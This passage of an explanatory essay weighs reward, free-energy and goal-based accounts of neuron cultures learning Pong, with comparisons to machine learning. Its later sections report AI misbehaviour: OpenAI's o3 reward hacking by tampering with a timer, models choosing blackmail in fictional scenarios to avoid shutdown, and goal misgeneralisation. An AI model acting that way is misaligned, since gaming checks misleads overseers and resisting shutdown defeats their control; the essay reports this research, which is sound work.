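*G*(π) = −E[ln *p*(*o*)] − *H*(*o*).

This has the form of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives reward plus a bonus for variety. If each plan also has only one possible outcome, *H*(*o*) is zero and only the expected reward remains.

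### Is predictability a reward by another name?

Scientific American summed up the feedback in Pong as "chaos was punishment, and order was reward". Whether the theory implies this depends on the culture's preferences. A hit always brings the regular burst of pulses, and a miss brings one of eight random patterns. If the culture prefers no pattern over another, the preference term is the same for a hit and a miss. The information term is zero for both if the culture already knows whether it has hit or missed, because it then learns nothing more from the pattern. Expected free energy is therefore equal for both, so the culture has no reason to hit the ball.

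To predict that the culture will come to favour hits, a modeller has to add an assumption about preferences. One option is to let preferences come from experience, so that common patterns become preferred ones. After equal numbers of hits and misses, the burst makes up half of all feedback and each random pattern a sixteenth, which gives surprises of 0.69 and 2.77. Another option is to define preferences over hidden states instead of observations. The model then adds a separate penalty for unpredictability, which is ln 8 (about 2.08) for a miss and zero for a hit. With either option, predictability acts as a reward in the model because the modeller's assumption makes it one.

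This is still an unusual reward because the value of a predictable signal depends on what the learner has already learned, unlike a designer's fixed +1 for a hit. If the same pattern followed every miss, it would stop discouraging misses once the culture had learned it.

The rival explanation of the Pong result involves a more ordinary reward. If the burst after a hit strengthens the connections that were active just before it, the burst acts like the factor *r* in a dopamine-based rule, because it arrives after success and determines how much those connections change. The designer would then have delivered a reward through an electrode. Among the explanations of learning in cultures, only the stimulus regulation principle has no counterpart to a reward, because under that principle success only ends a random search.

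### The exchange between Byrnes and Leventov

Two bloggers argued over much the same question in 2023. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes imagines a lizard that moves to warm spots when cold and to cool spots when hot. We could say that its brain runs a reinforcement-learning algorithm with a reward for the right temperature, or that the lizard "predicts" a constant body temperature and acts to make the prediction come true. Byrnes thinks the second description only adds confusion.

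His stronger argument is that changing predictions and changing the world are different learning problems. The observation that contradicts a prediction also shows what the right prediction would have been, but a failed action does not show which action would have worked. In the dish, a miss does not indicate which spikes would have moved the paddle to the ball, so a culture that learns from feedback has to solve a reinforcement-learning problem, whatever the signal is called.

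Roman Leventov (2023), in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, answers that neither description of the lizard is the default, and that scientists should find out which algorithm better predicts its behaviour. He prefers active inference because it includes reinforcement learning as a limiting case and clearly defines a goal as a belief about the future. He gives the Pong cultures as an example that is hard to make sense of any other way.

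Some explanations of a culture fall between simulating every neuron and applying a general theory such as active inference or maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Stimulation avoidance and strengthening by the burst both describe a culture without simulating each cell, and their predictions differ from those of active inference. In the comments, Leventov argued that a uniform culture leaves no room for explanations at this middle level. He said that simulating every neuron has failed even for a worm with 302 of them, and he conceded that active inference and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning would be indistinguishable in a culture.

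Byrnes doubts that the cultures learned Pong and suspects that the analysis was selective. The data don't justify that much doubt, because the gain in rally length would probably remain after correcting for repeated sessions with the same cultures. He also guessed that if the two kinds of stimulation did have different effects, the cause would be their waveforms rather than their predictability, and no experiment has contradicted this so far.

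Byrnes later added that people can want something without expecting it and expect something without wanting it. The mathematics allows for this by using separate distributions for the observations a plan is expected to produce and the observations the system prefers, although calling both "beliefs" hides the difference. Something still has to determine the preferences. Leventov accepts that the free-energy principle does not explain where they come from and treats them as a starting assumption of active inference. The reward function in reinforcement learning is also a starting assumption.

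### The dark-room problem

The standard explanation for why organisms that act to reduce surprise don't stay in a dark, silent room is that surprise depends on the organism's model. An animal whose model gives a high probability to being fed will find an empty room more and more surprising as it gets hungry. An animal that minimizes expected free energy also has another reason to leave, because a room where nothing happens offers no information.

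The reply works for animals, but only by including hunger in the prior preferences. Byrnes argues that the Pong experiment then no longer supports the theory. The experiment used unpredictable pulses and was meant to show that neurons avoid input they cannot predict, but "surprise" would now also cover departures from what a body needs.

It is also unclear what a culture could prefer, since evolution did not prepare isolated cortical cells to play a video game. Friston asks whether organoids can learn the causal structure of their surroundings from scratch, or whether they need expectations built in by evolution. An older experiment suggests that intact tissue can have such expectations. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* describes a lamprey's brainstem that steered a robot and tended to compensate when researchers changed the sensitivity of the sensors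 on one side, even though they had set no goal and gave no training stimulation.

In the experiments by Masumori and colleagues, cultures that could not stop the stimulation responded to it less and less, as if they had cut themselves off from it. This would be a good solution for a system that minimises surprise and has no needs, so the cultures may have found an equivalent of staying in a dark room.

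### Rewards for low surprise and for high surprise

Machine-learning researchers have built the idea into agents directly. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *SMiRL*, short for surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, gave an agent the reward

*r* = ln *p*(*s*),

where *p* is a model the agent fits to the situations it has met so far. Familiar situations earn more. With no other reward, agents learned to clear rows in *Tetris*, where an untidy pile keeps producing new situations, and a simulated humanoid learned to avoid falling.

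Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, did the reverse. Their agents earned

*r* = −ln *p*(*next observation* | *current observation, action*),

so they did best when their predictions failed. Apart from the choice of what to predict, this is the same quantity with the opposite sign. When such an agent controlled both paddles in Pong, its rallies also grew longer, and they eventually became so long that they broke the game emulator.

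Longer rallies are therefore weak evidence for either sign. In ordinary Pong, a miss ends the rally and returns the game to a familiar starting position, so a curious agent has a reason to keep the rally going. In the dish, a miss brought random pulses that the culture could not learn to predict, so an agent rewarded for failed predictions should learn to miss. Burda and colleagues saw a similar weakness when they put a television showing random images in a maze and it distracted the agents from exploring.

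An agent that minimises expected free energy would not have this problem, because it values information rather than prediction error. Random images are hard to predict but reveal nothing about hidden states, so their information term is zero. The designer of a surprise-based agent must still decide which quantity to use and what sign to give it.

### How machine learning specifies rewards

For the language models behind chatbots, developers now combine several sources of reward. One is a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It typically gives each answer a score *r* such that

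P(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

If the scores differ by 1, the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. A second source of reward is an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation gives the right number. Developers also write principles and have another model score answers against them. In each case, the result is used in an update rule that the developers know in full.

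The hit in Pong is most like an automatic check, since the software can test it exactly. A system can pass such a check without doing what the designer wanted, which is called reward hacking. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30% of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one case it had to make a program faster and tampered with the timer instead. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in 0.7% of 1,087 attempts. METR suggests that the difference arose because o3 could see the full scoring code in the research tasks.

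A culture has no access to the scoring code, so it can exploit a criterion only by happening on activity that satisfies it. This makes elaborate exploits unlikely, but simple ones are still possible because they require no understanding.

### What exploiting the feedback would look like in a dish

The clearest example is a simulation by Sinapayen and colleagues. Only one of two groups of neurons was supposed to become active, but the two met the criterion by firing at different moments. The researchers had to change the feedback to get the intended result, as a programmer would fix a faulty reward function.

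In Pong, the results for aces and long rallies are evidence against a culture simply keeping the paddle where the ball often arrives. They do not rule out a paddle that sweeps up and down in a rhythm that happens to fit the ball's fixed speed. Pairing each recorded paddle track with the ball from a different rally would help to detect this, because a paddle that moves independently of the ball should score about as well after the swap.

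A culture could also respond less to the random pulses and keep missing. Activity in the sensory and motor areas became more closely correlated during play, so the cultures had not stopped responding to stimulation altogether. But only a comparison of early and late misses within a session would show whether their response to the feedback gradually weakened. Without that comparison, it remains possible that some cultures reduced the effect of the pulses by responding less to them.

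Software that optimises a score can find shortcuts as well. If the filter for stimulation pulses fails, as it did in the Pong pilot, a program that rewards hits will favour a layout in which leaking current moves the paddle to the ball.

The software in the *Doom* demonstration has more freedom to take such shortcuts. The DOOM Neuron documentation advises users to check whether the decoder has learned a fixed policy and whether the encoder is compensating for the loss of a real signal. The game's reward doesn't require the neurons to contribute, so a system that played equally well without them would receive the same reward.

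### Whether the designer's work disappears

The free-energy account could mean much less work for the designer. If unpredictable input drives every culture away from whatever precedes it, the designer needs only a criterion and a source of random pulses. The same feedback should then work for any task, and the designer would not have to find out what a particular culture responds to.

Later experiments give little sign of such a shortcut. Zhou and colleagues used one feedback rule throughout but still needed a long search for settings that worked. The search also changed the feedback, because the feedback pulses used the same current and pulse width as the encoding. In the digit experiment, accuracy fell under feedback with every encoding but one. Schottlender and colleagues conclude that an encoding must both suit the feedback and produce responses that the decoder can distinguish.

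The decoder also helps determine which activity the feedback favours. If an experimenter swaps "up" and "down" in the decoder, activity that used to produce a hit will produce a miss, so the same feedback rule will favour different activity. A programmer who writes "+1 for a hit" can let the learning algorithm find the internal changes that increase the reward. In a dish, the experimenter has to choose electrodes, pulse rates and timing that make such learning possible, often by trial and error.

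The decision about when to stop training can also depend on a score. Hill (2025), in *Structural Plasticity as Active Inference*, simulated a network of 30 movable cells that learned to balance a pole by reducing local prediction errors. The network received no reward, and Hill concludes that reducing those errors was sufficient. But continued learning made the network unstable, so Hill locked its parameters once it had succeeded. This required a measure of success, which the learning rule did not contain. Across 100 successful networks, the locked versions then balanced the pole in 82% of tests on average.

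The designer of a culture experiment does not have to write an update rule or decide how many points a hit is worth, but has less control than a programmer. A programmer can attach any value to any outcome, while an experimenter can use only signals that already change the tissue in a useful way. Robbins and colleagues used software to search for those signals, and they had to give the software a reward to guide the search.

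## Whether the cultures acquired goals

A culture trained using an experimenter's success criterion may or may not acquire a goal of its own. *Two notions of a goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the success metric used in training from the target states a learner goes on to pursue. A target state counts as a learned goal only if the system changes its behaviour to reach that state when its old behaviour no longer leads there.

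A culture that improves at Pong fits at least three descriptions:

- It aims to hit the ball.
- It aims to avoid random stimulation, and hitting the ball is a means to that.
- It has no aim. The feedback changed its connections, so the position signal now sets off more useful spikes.

The researchers' statements support different answers. Monash University's press release calls the task goal-directed. In it, Friston says that the cultures learned to make their world more predictable, which suggests that they aimed to avoid random pulses, but he also says that they have "no sense of reward and punishment". Zhou and colleagues use terms that do not require the culture to have an aim. They define reinforcing feedback as feedback that encourages outcomes the designer favours, and they call the other kind "plasticity inducing" because its purpose is to make the culture develop different connections.

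### How psychologists test for goals in animals

A rat may press a lever for food because it wants the food and knows that pressing produces it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the movement. Psychologists call the first a goal-directed action and the second a habit. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine did much to establish the distinction and the tests for it. Balleine explains in *Corticostriatal Intrusions* that a goal-directed action depends on its consequences and their value, whereas a habit depends on what comes before it.

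Outcome devaluation tests whether an action depends on the current value of its outcome. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual design. After a rat has learned to press a lever for pellets, the experimenter gives it pellets away from the lever, then an injection that makes it ill. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing delivers no pellets, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now has a bad result. If it presses less than a rat that had the pellets and the illness on separate days, it must have combined two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. A rat that keeps pressing for a pellet it would refuse to eat is acting from habit.

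Contingency degradation tests whether the animal is sensitive to the link between the action and the outcome. Suppose a press produces food with probability *p*(food | press). The experimenter adds free food until

*p*(food | no press) = *p*(food | press).

Pressing now makes no difference, and a goal-directed animal stops. In a harsher version called omission, pressing delays the food.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, ran devaluation and omission tests on 27 mice that pressed a lever for chocolate or vanilla milkshake. One group had two days on the final training schedule, and the overtrained group had seven. To devalue a flavour, the researchers let the mice drink their fill of it before the test. The two-day group then pressed less for that flavour, but the overtrained mice pressed as much as before. In the omission test,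 a drink arrived every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the 20-second wait. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks.

### The same tests in a dish

Devaluation is hard to transfer to cultures because they don't eat or fall ill. But if a culture aims to avoid random pulses, an experimenter could pair the regular burst that follows a hit with random pulses. With the game switched off, the software would deliver the burst followed by four seconds of random pulses, about 50 times. A second group of cultures would get the same bursts and random pulses at unrelated times. Both groups would then play with the position signal but no feedback. A culture that hits the ball to avoid random pulses should now hit less often than one in the comparison group, because a hit leads to the burst and the burst leads to random pulses. A culture that aims to hit the ball should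 keep hitting it, and so should one whose connections simply favour hitting.

A second experiment can distinguish a culture with a flexible aim from one that only responds to stimulation in a fixed way. The experimenter swaps "up" and "down" in the decoder and withholds the feedback, but the culture still receives the position signal, which shows that the paddle is moving away from the ball. A culture with a flexible aim could use that signal to reverse its activity. In a culture without an aim, the same pulses would trigger the same spikes, and the paddle would keep moving the wrong way.

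To degrade the contingency, the software would send random pulses after hits as often as after misses.

| Test | Aims to hit the ball | Aims to avoid random pulses | No aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devaluation of the burst | Keeps hitting | Hits less | Keeps hitting |
| Decoder swapped, no feedback | Corrects its play | Corrects at first, then stops as misses prove harmless | Does not correct |
| Random pulses after hits and misses alike | Keeps hitting | Stops hitting | Depends on the plasticity rule |

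Nobody has published any of these tests on a Pong culture. The No-feedback cultures come closest to a test of the first aim, hitting the ball. They received the position signal throughout and did not improve, which is evidence against a built-in aim but not against one that other cultures acquired through feedback. The grid-world tests of "wrong decoders" used replayed recordings, so no living culture could correct its moves.

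Like the controls that Masumori's and Potter's groups ran, *Adaptive enhancement of learning protocol in hippocampal cultured networks* provides evidence on whether cultures need a link between action and feedback while they are learning. It reports 24 experiments on 17 cultures with Shahaf and Marom's method. The time to reach the chosen response fell in some cultures, while open-loop stimulation produced no such fall. However, the researchers averaged only the successful experiments to produce their learning curve, and they defined success as a fall in that time, so the curve was bound to go down.

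Even a well-controlled result of this kind would not establish a goal. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* describes rats whose spinal cords had been cut high in the back. One group received a shock to a leg muscle whenever the leg extended. Each rat in this group had a partner that received the same shocks at the same times, regardless of its own leg position. Only the rats whose leg position controlled the shock came to hold the leg bent for longer, and the change lasted into later tests. Sensitivity to the link between a response and its outcome therefore requires neither a brain nor a goal.

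### Problems with the dish version

The devaluation phase alone would take about seven minutes, and nobody knows whether a Pong culture's improvement lasts that long. The organoids lost their improvement within a 45-minute rest. The test can't work if the improvement fades while the game is off, so an experimenter would first have to show that a culture still plays better after seven minutes without the game than it did at the start.

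A negative result could also mean that the devaluation failed. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that weak devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Experimenters can check devaluation in a rat by offering it a pellet and seeing whether it refuses. They can't do this with a culture, but its response to the burst could serve as a rough substitute. If the pairing worked, activity after the burst should change only in the paired cultures.

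If a culture failed the test, overtraining would be a less convincing explanation. Overtraining turns actions into habits, but Bouton says this takes about 360 rewarded responses in standard lever-pressing experiments, and a culture playing Pong makes about 50 hits in a session. A rat with so little practice would normally still be goal-directed.

Until someone runs these tests, the description without an aim is the best justified. All three descriptions predict that the score will rise, but the other two also require the culture to represent an outcome and connect it with what it does. In rats, that ability depends on a loop through several brain regions. Balleine reports that rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, the striatum or the thalamus don't adjust their responses when the outcome's value or its link to the action changes. A flat layer of cortical cells has no striatum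 or thalamus. It might do the same job in another way, but that would need evidence.

### Rewards and learned goals in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have also debated whether a system's training signal becomes its goal. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a trained agent does not aim for reward. In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever processing led up to it, which was mostly about rubbish and bins. The robot may therefore come to seek out rubbish rather than button presses, even once it understands what the button does.

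*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the blogger Gwern, that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Whether this holds depends largely on the algorithm. A program that simulates possible futures and picks the one with the most predicted reward is designed to maximize reward. Turner's argument was about programs that become more likely to repeat what worked. Since 2022, Turner has come to think reward-seeking is more likely, because language models have already learned what a reward is before reinforcement learning begins.

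The same distinction applies to the cultures. The simulated Pong player that planned by active inference aimed to avoid ambiguous stimulation because its designers built that aim into its planning. A culture that changes through local plasticity is more like the programs Turner had in mind, since random pulses could change its connections without the culture ever trying to avoid them. Whether cultures aim to avoid random pulses therefore depends on whether they plan, and their improved scores do not show whether they do.

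A trained agent can also pursue the wrong target skilfully, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The standard early example is a 2022 study by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, which used a platform game called CoinRun. During training, the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so the agent could not have learned from the reward which one mattered.

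### How training carries over in recent language models

Researchers have since moved from showing such failures to testing which training prevents them. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from several companies sometimes chose blackmail in fictional scenarios, for example to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, to stop doing this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of trials across three kinds of scenario.

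They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also had the assistant explain its values, the rate fell to about 3%. In a third set of examples, a user described a dilemma that the assistant itself did not face, and the assistant gave careful advice. This set worked as well as the examples of resisting temptation, with about a twenty-eighth of the text.

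Training on scenarios close to the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this a risk in itself because it hides the remaining problem. They also caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that they can't fully explain why their better methods work.

What a learner acquires from a training signal also depends on what it has learned before. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, each on different documents about how it should behave, and then gave both the same training in how to behave. The models generalised to different values.

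That much is probably true of cultures as well. Each one starts with its own random wiring, so the same feedback could produce different dispositions in different dishes, and an average over dishes would hide this. The experiments on Claude are also a reason to test a culture on something it was not trained on. The Pong cultures were trained and scored on the same game, with the ball at one speed. Changing the speed for a few rallies would show whether they had learned to follow the ball or only a rhythm that suited the original speed.

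The cultures otherwise have little in common with language models. Part of the difference in scale is in how much input each receives. A million neurons may share hundreds of millions of connections, but a Pong culture received input through eight electrodes for 20 minutes, whereas a language model trains on a large share of all published text. The learning rule also differs, because nothing in a dish calculates how each synapse should change to improve the score. A model's weights also stay fixed after training, while the cultures had to relearn Pong in every session.

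The cultures differ most from Claude in planning. In one of the blackmail scenarios, a retrained Claude model wrote out five options, including blackmail, and gave reasons for choosing to comply with the shutdown. No experiment has shown that a culture represents the result of a move before making it. The most effective training for Claude relied on giving it reasons, which an experimenter cannot do with a culture.

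### Whether a cortex can acquire goals without drives

Steven Byrnes, the critic of the free-energy principle, gives a more general reason to doubt that a cortical culture could have goals. He argues that the cortex starts with almost no knowledge and learns during life, while older structures, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply innate drives such as hunger and the wish for company. These structures send signals, including dopamine, that shape the preferences the cortex learns. Without these signals, a cortex could still learn to predict its input, but it would have no source of preferences.

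Kagan said in Monash University's press release that his team used unpredictability because they had no direct access to dopamine systems or any other "real-time incentives". The cultures then improved. The drive was in the computer, where the software's feedback steered the cortical cells, a job Byrnes assigns to the brainstem. The improvement therefore does not count against his view.

Activity in cultures can shift towards an experimenter's criterion without dopamine. Experiments on severed spinal cords found the same in tissue with no cortex. Neither result shows that goals can form without drives, because no one has tested for goals. The culture experiments don't directly support Byrnes's view either, because a culture could lack goals for reasons other than missing drives, such as its small size or unnatural wiring.

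The animal tests fit his view in one respect. Balleine writes that animals assign value to outcomes through motivational and emotional processes. Feeding an animal devalues food because a full animal wants less of it. A culture has no hunger to satisfy, so the dish version of the test has to assume a preference for predictability, which comes from the theory being tested.

Adding dopamine neurons that the software makes fire after every hit would not show whether the cultures acquired goals, because the experimenter would still be deciding what counts as success. Testing Byrnes's claim would require tissue that produces its own signal, such as hypothalamic cells that respond to the sugar level in the dish, connected to cortical cells whose activity affects that level. An experimenter could then devalue the sugar by supplying plenty of it.

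### Whether the feedback could be a harm

*Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023) uses the Pong team's own free energy theory to consider whether a signal that cells work to avoid is bad for them. Friston and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms have proposed a theory of consciousness based on free energy, in which a creature feels rising uncertainty as "unpleasure" and falling uncertainty as pleasure. If a system like DishBrain were conscious in this way, the random pulses after a miss would train it by making it feel bad.

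They then turn to four conditions that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger considers necessary for suffering:

- The system is conscious.
- It has a model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own.
- It has preferences that something can frustrate, which produces a negative state.
- It cannot distance itself from that state.

Milford and colleagues find no clear evidence that DishBrain suffers, but they conclude that nothing in the DishBrain team's theory rules out suffering in a more complex successor. Metzinger wants a worldwide moratorium on research that risks creating artificial suffering. Milford and colleagues instead ask for strict limits on the number and type of neurons, the uses of such systems and the length of experiments, until researchers agree on what consciousness is and how to measure it.

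They report much of the case against their own argument. A culture has about a million neurons, while a human brain has nearly a hundred billion. Many theories also tie consciousness to circuits between the thalamus and the cortex, which a culture lacks. One clinical test of consciousness measures how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is, and they expect that a culture would be too small to score highly. Kagan's team had argued in a separate commentary that responding to stimuli does not imply experience, since patients with blindsight can react to things they report not seeing. The team also argued that banning medically promising research without evidence of consciousness could itself be unethical.

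The weakest step in the argument is the suggestion by Milford and colleagues that DishBrain might have a rudimentary model of the self. They reason that self-models seem to help organisms adapt, and DishBrain adapts. By that standard, the active-inference program that plays Pong might have one too. The link between uncertainty and displeasure is also narrower than it first appears, because Solms describes displeasure as a departure from a state that the body needs to maintain, such as its temperature, and an isolated culture has no body to regulate.

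The argument also assumes that the cells act to avoid the random pulses. If the burst after a hit produced the improvement, the experiment gives no evidence that they avoid anything. Behaviour that looks like avoidance can also be misleading. The rats with severed spinal cords held their legs in the position that prevented shocks, though no signal from the leg could reach the brain. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* reports that, on further analysis, the start of the shock reinforced the change, not its end.

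None of this rules out suffering in larger and more brain-like tissue, where the case for limits is stronger. Meanwhile, as an easy precaution, researchers can stop using random pulses after misses if cultures trained with only the burst after hits improve as much as those that receive both.
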